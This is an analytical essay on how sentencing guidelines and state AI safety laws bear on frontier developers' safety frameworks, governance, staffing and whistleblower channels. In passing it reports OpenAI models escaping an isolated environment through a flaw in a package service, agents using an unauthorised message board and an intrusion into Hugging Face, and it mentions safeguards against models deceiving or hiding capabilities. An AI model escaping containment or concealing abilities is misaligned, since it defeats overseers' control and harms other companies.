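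When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

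Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow enough that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

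A developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required report or publishes a deficient document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Such statements could also lead to criminal charges under older laws. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, but it has no such exemption for breaking the framework. A developer that breaks its framework because it honestly misread a rule could therefore still face a penalty, although the Attorney General might seek a smaller one.

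Federal prosecutors could also learn a lot from the records that developers must keep and file. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. California officials may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the federal government, so a developer's filing under a state civil statute could become evidence in a federal criminal investigation.

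### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble SB 53, but neither was in force in early December 2026. The law firm Davis Polk reports that New York's final version, signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the final amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

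New York may eventually set firmer standards than California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. If the department used that power to specify how developers must test or secure their models, a developer could not avoid the standard by editing its framework.

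Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. According to Wilson Sonsini, most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the provisions on frameworks and audits take effect later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the audit requirement to 1 January 2028 and lists the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

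Those audits could matter more in a criminal case than the penalties. Without an audit, a prosecutor has to work out from technical records whether the developer broke its framework, and the developer will have its own experts. An auditor's written finding of a violation would make this much easier, and managers who had received it would find it hard to claim they didn't know. Repeated clean audits would be some of the developer's best evidence that it followed its rules.

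Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". A company that follows it keeps a safety framework, assesses and reduces the risks, and writes a report on each model. Under the act as adopted, the European Commission could fine these providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

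These sums are far larger than the American penalties, but an American judge would probably not treat a European code as a regulation "applicable" to research in San Francisco. A prosecutor could more easily use the code as evidence of industry practice. A developer that followed it in Europe would find it awkward to argue in California that its requirements were unrealistic.

### OpenAI's two documents

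OpenAI wrote its companion document of May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with these laws in mind. OpenAI designates the document as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it as the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the European code. OpenAI describes the older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
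|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting the baseline requirements of AI laws |
| Models | No legal computing threshold | Models that SB 53 or the EU's rules cover |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
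| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers |
| If the risk is too high | At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not release the model unless further measures reduce the risk enough |

The new document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and in some ways it looks more like an ordinary compliance program. OpenAI names the company responsible for obeying SB 53, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and promises continuing legal and compliance reviews to check that staff follow the framework. Its chief compliance officer and general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the framework, and its lawyers run the process for making them. OpenAI also screens and trains its personnel and monitors for unusual activity. A prosecutor would recognise these as features of a compliance program, but the reviews concern AI safety laws, so they would not necessarily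 catch a bribe or a false invoice.

The new document is also more loosely worded. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and it describes its approach to manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Such wording is hard to violate, which protects OpenAI in a civil case under SB 53. It is less useful under §8B2.1, where the company has to show that its standards and controls can reduce the likelihood of crime.

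OpenAI's strictest rule, an explicit duty to halt development, is in its older document, the Preparedness Framework. The new framework's top tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the older document's Critical threshold, which Astra reached, but does not repeat that duty. If OpenAI had continued developing Astra, it might have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaking the new framework, which it designated under SB 53.

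California could answer that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also says the two documents together describe its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for more on how it decides to release models. No one is known to have tested this argument in court.

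In a criminal case, separating the documents would give OpenAI less protection. A company must take reasonable steps to ensure that its compliance program is followed, whether or not a statute requires the program. If OpenAI offered the Preparedness Framework as part of its program, it could hardly excuse a breach by calling the framework voluntary.

A prosecutor would still have to distinguish a broken rule from a control that failed. OpenAI states in its new framework that models run in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. Two months after the framework was published, OpenAI's models escaped from such an environment. According to KQED, the environment had one permitted route out, a service for fetching software packages, and the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service. On those facts, OpenAI did isolate the models, but inadequately. That is bad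 for OpenAI, but it is different from employees failing to isolate the models because they were in a hurry.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the only one of the two documents that existed then.

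The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that the company's safety framework required for models with High cybersecurity risk. Those safeguards were meant to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety report released with the model, describes it as OpenAI's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The dispute was over which safeguards the framework required.

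OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. OpenAI said it had complied because its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

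The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's factual claims about the model's autonomy. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones. OpenAI was therefore deciding both what its rule meant and whether the model met the condition it had read into the rule.

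A judge would probably hesitate to find a breach if the text could reasonably be read as OpenAI reads it. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification with the model, after it had decided to release it. A memo written before that decision, in which someone with authority explained the rule and why it did not apply, would be much better evidence. OpenAI may also have changed its framework rather than clarified it. If adding the condition was a material modification, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days.

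The state Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, no action to collect a penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. OpenAI disputes the allegation, and a federal judge should not treat it as proof.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a series of intrusions by its AI agents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate monitoring and safeguards, and of obstructing its investigation. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment but printed no reply. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older, broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, which was written for frontier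 developers. SB 53 could still come into the case, because California's unfair competition law allows claims based on violations of other statutes.

### Which standard a judge would apply

Which of the three state laws could supply a standard depends partly on the date of the crime. For an offence in 2026, only California's could, and New York's follows in 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) already calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". That fairly describes what a large developer has to plan for, but a judge would still have to decide which laws had taken effect and whether they covered the company and the model.

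The federal government has so far added little. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by early October 2026, OpenAI and other developers had promised the White House more internal oversight and independent auditing. The agreement is nonbinding, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would have to make their commitments more specific. Such a promise is not a governmental regulation, but it could become industry practice once companies carry it out. If most leading developers had independent auditors by 2028, a developer without one would look careless even in a state that did not require audits.

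Pending bills, such as the FRONTIER Act, set no standard until they become law. A federal statute could substantially change the law that applies to developers, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. For incident reporting, California's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53, and developers can then choose to follow it instead.

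Industry practice may help a prosecutor more than any of these texts. In SB 53's findings, the legislature describes writing, using and publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. That would make it hard for a developer to excuse having no framework. The practice is less clear on details such as when to stop building a model, which a third of the frameworks in METR's tally do not cover.

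Industry practice can also get worse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED. Note 2(B) penalizes a company for falling behind its industry, so it is of little use when the whole industry lowers its standards. If the leading companies drop the same promise, a developer that never made it no longer looks unusual.

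### Rules that a developer can rewrite

SB 53 makes a framework look more like part of a compliance program because employees now have a legal reason to follow it. Section 8B2.1 requires a company to promote "a commitment to compliance with the law", and the Commission does not limit this to criminal law. A developer that follows SB 53 carefully can therefore offer its record as evidence of a good compliance culture. If a developer is willing to break the law and pay a $1 million penalty, a prosecutor can use that as evidence that it lacks this commitment.

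But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. No official has to approve the plan or the changes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments". SB 53 requires a developer to explain such a change but does not prevent it.

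Under Note 2(B), a developer could even benefit from promising less. Suppose one company promises to test every model monthly and misses a month, while a competitor promises to test "as appropriate" and does so twice a year. The first company has failed to follow its framework, and the second may not have. A judge who looked only for broken promises would penalise the more careful company. The judge should also ask whether each program was reasonably designed, as §8B2.1 requires, and how it compares with industry practice.

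Under the 30-day rule, a developer could also loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day that would have violated the old version, and publish its justification a few weeks later. This might satisfy SB 53, but a prosecutor would see a company that changed its rules to fit a decision it had already made. A developer that tightened its tests after an incident would find the change much easier to explain.

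SB 53's penalties are civil, which also limits how far the law can turn a framework into a compliance program. Breaking a framework is not in itself a crime, so a department that prevents every breach may not have prevented any criminal conduct. For example, a developer could comply fully with SB 53 while its sales staff fixed prices.

In practice, developers mostly need better records. For each promise in the framework, a developer should be able to name the person responsible and produce dated evidence that the work was done. If a promise is unclear, someone with authority should settle its meaning in writing before the company releases the model.

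## Board oversight, authority and resources

The person who decides that meaning may have to rule against the company's commercial interests. At the leading developers, the chief executive or a senior scientist usually makes the decision, and a prosecutor would want to know who could have overruled them.

### What the board and its officers must do

Under §8B2.1(b)(2), the board must know what the compliance program contains and how it operates, and exercise reasonable oversight of it. Senior executives must ensure the program is effective, and at least one specific executive must have overall responsibility for it. The people who run it day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. If they are not the executives with overall responsibility, they should normally brief the board at least once a year.

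The Commission does not explicitly require any of these people to be independent. Prosecutors care about independence much more. Under the ECCP, they consider whether compliance staff have enough seniority, enough resources and enough "autonomy from management". They may ask whether the head of compliance has another job at the company, and whether compliance staff ever meet directors without senior managers in the room. Some of their other questions are about the company's record:

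- Has the company stopped, changed or looked harder at any deal because of compliance concerns?
- How high is turnover among compliance staff?
- Has the company refused their requests for resources, and on what grounds?
- Does it put far more money and technology into finding opportunities than into finding risks?

A developer needs dated, documented examples to answer these questions, and its framework alone is not enough. For the question about deals, the nearest equivalent at an AI company is usually a delayed model release, though developers also sign large contracts to which the question could apply directly.

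Direct access to the board can also help a company at sentencing. A company normally loses credit for its program if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. It can keep the credit only if it meets several conditions, including that the people running the program have express authority to speak to the board personally and promptly about possible crimes. This condition matters a great deal at companies where a few executives make most of the important decisions.

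### Who decides on a release

The table compares four developers based on their published frameworks and, for OpenAI, the agreements it made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025.

| Developer | Who decides on release | Who can overrule them | Who reports to the board, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers; in one situation, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve first | The chief executive and the officer, after each risk report (every three to six months); the company also gives quarterly updates on reported violations |
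| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The leadership, when the committee requires it; no fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, such as a safety council | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | A leadership team, after staff review the risks | Not specified | Not specified |

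Anthropic has the most detailed arrangement of the four. Its experts draft a risk report, and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Sending the criticism is a good idea because directors who see only a finished recommendation may never learn that the staff disagreed.

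The drawback is that the board usually hears about a decision only after it has been made. The exception is when Anthropic believes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and decides to go ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. A stronger check makes sense here because a company is especially likely to fool itself with this kind of argument. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the exception applies.

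The RSO also oversees resources, handles reports of violations, interprets the policy and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. The contract review is close to what prosecutors look for when they ask about deals, but to get much credit for it, Anthropic would need to produce a contract that the RSO had blocked or changed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited power. The company's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The leadership can also make a decision without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require information, but under the Preparedness Framework that information comes from the leadership. The group has no express right to take a disagreement to the committee, so if the chief executive rejected the group's advice, the committee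 might hear about it only from the chief executive.

Google DeepMind and Meta have published much less about their boards. Google DeepMind's framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a capability threshold only after the appropriate governance body accepts the safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough. The February 2025 version named three such bodies as examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month leaves release decisions to a leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

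Neither company's framework sets out a reporting line from these bodies to the parent company's directors. Both companies probably have fuller internal rules, which prosecutors could subpoena. But a judge with only the public documents could not tell whether either board was "knowledgeable" about its company's framework, as §8B2.1 requires.

### Releases that OpenAI's committee delayed

The best public evidence of real authority comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, who co-founded the company, accused them of abandoning its charitable mission. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him from the transcript as saying there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay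 of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused delays. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

Many companies would struggle to give prosecutors as good an answer. The ECCP includes transactions that a company "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized", and under oath, Kolter described both stopping and further scrutiny. But his account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee, or that it never asked for anything very expensive. A prosecutor would request the minutes. The two formal delays would be much stronger evidence of oversight if the minutes showed that the committee had found a problem managers had missed or played down.

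Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely telling others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was only assuming that the lawyer's account was true. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), though the case was about the company's charitable purpose and did not test its safety procedures. The release also came before the committee existed.

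OpenAI has since strengthened the committee. In 2024 it made the committee an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee that year. Under the 2025 restructuring agreements, the committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and can require safeguards, including halting a release. Few companies have given a board committee so much formal power over their main product. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

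The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board. The tenth, Kolter, has "full observation rights" there, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and had not named one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The coalition also counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, a major customer, and whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024. Even an honest director may find it harder to vote to hold back a model when their own company depends on OpenAI's models.

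A committee's power to halt a release is also of little use if warnings do not reach it. OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board in May 2026. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated staff to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

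Section 8B2.1 refers to the governing authority of "the organization", meaning the company being sentenced. Prosecutors would probably charge one of OpenAI's companies, but the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. A judge might well ignore the distinction because nine of the ten directors sit on both boards, although the exception is Kolter, the director who knows most about the framework.

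For ordinary crimes, a prosecutor might be more interested in OpenAI's audit committee than in the committee that reviews model safety. If an executive had misled investors about a test result, for example, the audit committee would be a more natural place to report it. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to have an Audit and Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership, but OpenAI may just not have published this information.

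### What happened to the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the intrusion. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, so it did much of the everyday work under the Preparedness Framework. According to the report, OpenAI was streamlining before selling shares to the public.

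"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for repeating the claim that the team had been disbanded. It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

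As *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The two accounts disagree mostly about whether a team still exists when its work is divided in this way. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganisation, telling staff that more advanced technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist. His argument is reasonable, because safety staff who work next to the people training a model can find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. The ECCP doesn't prescribe a structure, but prosecutors may ask why a company chose the one it has.

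Prosecutors would test Brockman's explanation against documents from the time. A memo showing that the old team had learned about dangerous training runs too late would support it, but one that discussed only costs and the share sale would not. Prosecutors would also want to know who now looks at all the risks together. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at working without supervision may be dangerous because it can do both, and a specialist in either subject could miss this. Jain may have the job of looking at the risks together. If so, OpenAI can name a specific individual, as §8B2.1 requires, but it would still have to show that she has direct access to the board.

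OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, lets the head of preparedness, among others, propose changes to it. The reorganisation left it unclear who holds that post, because OpenAI's August statement did not name a successor to Scandinaro. This matters little in practice, since the others can still propose changes, but an investigator would notice if a company had assigned a compliance role to a vacant post.

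### Turnover among safety staff

The reported change to the Preparedness team at the end of July followed a bigger one earlier that month. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety while OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described Heidecke's replacement as an executive in charge of both. OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, also left that summer. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the company fired several safety researchers in October, a dispute mainly relevant to the treatment of people who raise concerns.

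Leadership had also changed earlier. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months, a change OpenAI had not announced. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed", which made it hard to know what OpenAI had committed to, whether it had followed through and who was responsible. This is one anonymous person's recollection, but if several colleagues gave similar testimony, OpenAI would have trouble showing that its staff understood the framework well enough to follow it.

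The ECCP mentions the turnover rate, which can't be calculated from a list of departures alone. OpenAI employs thousands of people in an industry where competitors recruit aggressively, and news outlets are more likely to cover a safety researcher who leaves than one who stays. A fair analysis would compare safety staff with other researchers of similar rank over the same period, including the reasons they gave for leaving. Frequent changes in safety leadership are a problem even if the overall rate is normal, because each new head has to learn which promises the company has made. In a prosecution, the company might also have nobody left who could explain why it had approved a particular model.

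### Money, staff and computing power

A prosecutor would judge most companies' resources by headcount and budget, but computing power may be a better measure for an AI developer. Safety teams need it to test models and to run the systems that monitor them, and the company can't use those same chips to train or sell its next product.

OpenAI has some good evidence on resources. The security controls it announced in August add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes, which needed substantial engineering work. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the intrusion had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small for a company that raised $122 billion in March 2026, but the continuing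 20% increase is substantial because it grows with the company's training runs.

OpenAI announced this spending after its models had broken into another company. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent. If OpenAI had planned and budgeted for the safeguards before July, a judge assessing the program as it stood at the time of the offence should give the company more credit. If it had rejected the same proposal in the spring because of the cost, the new spending would draw attention to that refusal.

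In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He did not describe a particular request or say who had refused it, so his statement is weaker evidence than a rejected budget proposal would be. But prosecutors would know to ask for records of the team's requests and any refusals.

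Anthropic makes its RSO responsible for seeing that the policy has sufficient resources, but the policy includes no figure for staff or computing. Anthropic does publish safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and report on whether it meets them. It says public goals help protect work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This unusually open admission would help Anthropic if it could show that it often put safety work first when the two conflicted, but would hurt it if it kept falling behind on the goals whenever a product was due.

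Spending on AI safety would not necessarily satisfy §8B2.1, which is about preventing crime. A developer could use a fifth of its computing power to keep models contained and still have too few lawyers to check its statements to investors. Prosecutors would therefore look at the budgets of both the safety team and the compliance department.

### When the safety officer also runs research

The biggest weakness in these arrangements is that the people with the most authority over safety often also have the job of building the models. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it said that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would serve as Responsible Scaling Officer, taking over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The current policy does not name the officer. At Google DeepMind, co-founder Shane Legg has led the AGI Safety Council while also serving as chief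 AGI scientist. OpenAI's July merger put safety and research under the same executive.

A chief scientist who is also the safety officer has a conflict of interest. They might spend a year and several hundred million dollars on a model, then have to consider delaying it because late tests suggest that it has crossed a threshold. They may own a lot of stock whose value depends on the release, and they will naturally remember why they thought the model was worth building. The conflict is worse if they also interpret the rules, because a disputed reading can decide whether a release goes ahead, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

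OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a different weakness. Its members may be willing to oppose a release, but the leadership can reject their advice and choose not to reappoint them a year later. A prosecutor would ask how often the leadership had overruled the group. If it never had, the group's advice may always have been persuasive, or the group may have learned to give the advice the leadership wanted.

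A founder is more independent of pressure from above than an ordinary compliance officer. A chief executive can easily ignore or dismiss a mid-level lawyer, but it is much harder to ignore a co-founder whom the researchers admire. Kaplan would also easily meet the Commission's requirement that someone senior have overall responsibility. But founders are not independent of their own interest in the result.

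Anthropic makes the chief executive and the RSO jointly responsible for the final decision but does not explain what happens if they disagree, though it could do so with one sentence in the policy. The RSO's power also depends on how such a disagreement is resolved. If the chief executive's view prevails, the RSO is only an adviser. If both must agree before a model is released, the RSO has a veto, which is far more power than OpenAI gives its advisory group.

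### Whether technical decisions need technical owners

Developers have a good reason for giving the job to scientists. Deciding whether a model can help someone make a virus, or whether it deliberately did badly on a test, requires understanding how the model works. An officer without that understanding, even a former prosecutor with an excellent record in bribery cases, would have to rely on the researchers to explain the tests and so would not be independent of them in practice.

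This is a strong argument for a technical expert but a weaker one for an expert who also runs research. Banks faced a similar problem with the models their traders use to price complicated investments. Only mathematicians can check those models properly, so banks hire mathematicians to check them who report to someone other than the head of trading. An AI developer could likewise hire researchers to assess its models and have them report to a board committee. It would probably have to pay them as much as the researchers who build the models, and the ECCP includes a question about how compliance staff compare with other employees in pay and rank.

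The other reply is that the guidelines let a program's structure vary with the size of the company. The commentary to §8B2.1 allows a small organisation to use existing staff instead of hiring separate compliance staff, and allows its board to manage the work directly. This would have been a fair defence for Anthropic in 2021, when a few founders did almost everything. It is a poor defence for companies with thousands of employees, especially OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

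A developer's size still matters to a limited extent, because few people can assess the most advanced models and the developer may be unable to find enough of them for two separate departments. Prosecutors should accept some overlap if the company has added other checks, such as outside reviewers or a second executive who can receive complaints about the safety officer. Anthropic already provides for both, and a member of its board can receive complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

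For AI that can automate most research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry control and monitor powerful insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that nobody can get around the rules on using the models. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. Prosecutors already want something similar from a compliance program, which is supposed to work even when the person breaking the law is in charge.

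OpenAI could improve oversight without reorganising by giving the chair of the Safety Advisory Group the right to meet the Safety and Security Committee without executives present. It could also require the leadership to send the committee a written explanation, before release, whenever it rejects the group's advice. The chief executive would still make the decision, but the directors would hear about the disagreement in time to act on it.

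## Reporting channels and discipline

Directors can also learn about a problem from the employees who saw it, if those employees know whom to tell and don't expect to lose their jobs for reporting it.

### What judges and prosecutors look for

Section 8B2.1(b)(5)(C) of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) requires a company to "have and publicize" a system through which employees and agents can report possible crimes, or ask for advice about them, without fear of retaliation. The system may allow anonymous or confidential reports. Under §8B2.1(b)(6), the company must also enforce its program consistently, with incentives for following it and discipline for people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect them. A manager who ignored obvious signs of fraud may therefore deserve discipline even if they took no part in it. Under note 5, adequate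 discipline is "a necessary component of enforcement", but its form depends on the case.

Prosecutors want proof that all this happens in practice. In the ECCP, the U.S. Department of Justice treats confidential reporting as "highly probative" of whether a company can detect and prevent misconduct. Its questions include:

- Can employees report anonymously, and if not, why not?
- Has anyone used the channel?
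- Does the company check whether employees know about it and feel comfortable using it?
- Does the company test it, for example by following one report from start to finish?
- How long does an investigation take on average?
- Are penalties consistent across ranks, offices and countries?
- Has the company ever cancelled or recovered an executive's pay because of misconduct?

Answering most of these questions requires numbers. A developer would be in a strong position, even with a short written policy, if it could show, for example, that it had received forty reports in a year, finished a typical investigation in five weeks and disciplined three people, including a vice-president. A hotline that nobody has called is harder to interpret, because the staff may have had nothing to report or may not have trusted it.

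The Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Policy of March 2026 offers leniency to companies that report themselves, cooperate and fix what went wrong. The department still expects those companies to discipline their employees, according to *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### How a report moves through Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, describes that first version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy was for employees and board members, though it also seemed to cover research partners and outside evaluators. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. Reports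 went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), Jared Kaplan, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic gave its staff a revised version in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route helps under §8B2.1 because the Commission wants employees to be able to "seek guidance" as well as report. An engineer who suspects that a test was inadequate can ask about it without accusing a colleague.

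The main steps are in the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, most recently revised in July. Employees can report by name or anonymously and choose who receives the report. Their options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report proves correct. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board, and it may also tell the public. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, so directors can see whether managers are dismissing nearly all of them.

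If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. This is better than sending it only to the president, but Anthropic does not require the director to be independent, so an executive with a seat on the board would qualify. The Responsible Scaling Policy also does not explicitly bar the RSO from taking part in the case. The exception could apply often because the RSO approves releases and interprets the policy, so a report of a serious breach will often be about something the RSO decided.

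The Responsible Scaling Policy does not name an investigator or set a deadline for investigations. Anthropic could fix both problems by sending any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to an independent director, who would hire an outside lawyer to investigate within a fixed time.

The reporting line also covers a narrow subject. AIWI notes that other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover violations of law and misconduct unrelated to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Even Anthropic's legally binding safety rules are in a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. An employee who found a breach of only that framework might not know whether to report it through this line. Anthropic may well have another suitable channel. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found three main channels for safety concerns on the company's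 website that November.

### OpenAI's two tracks

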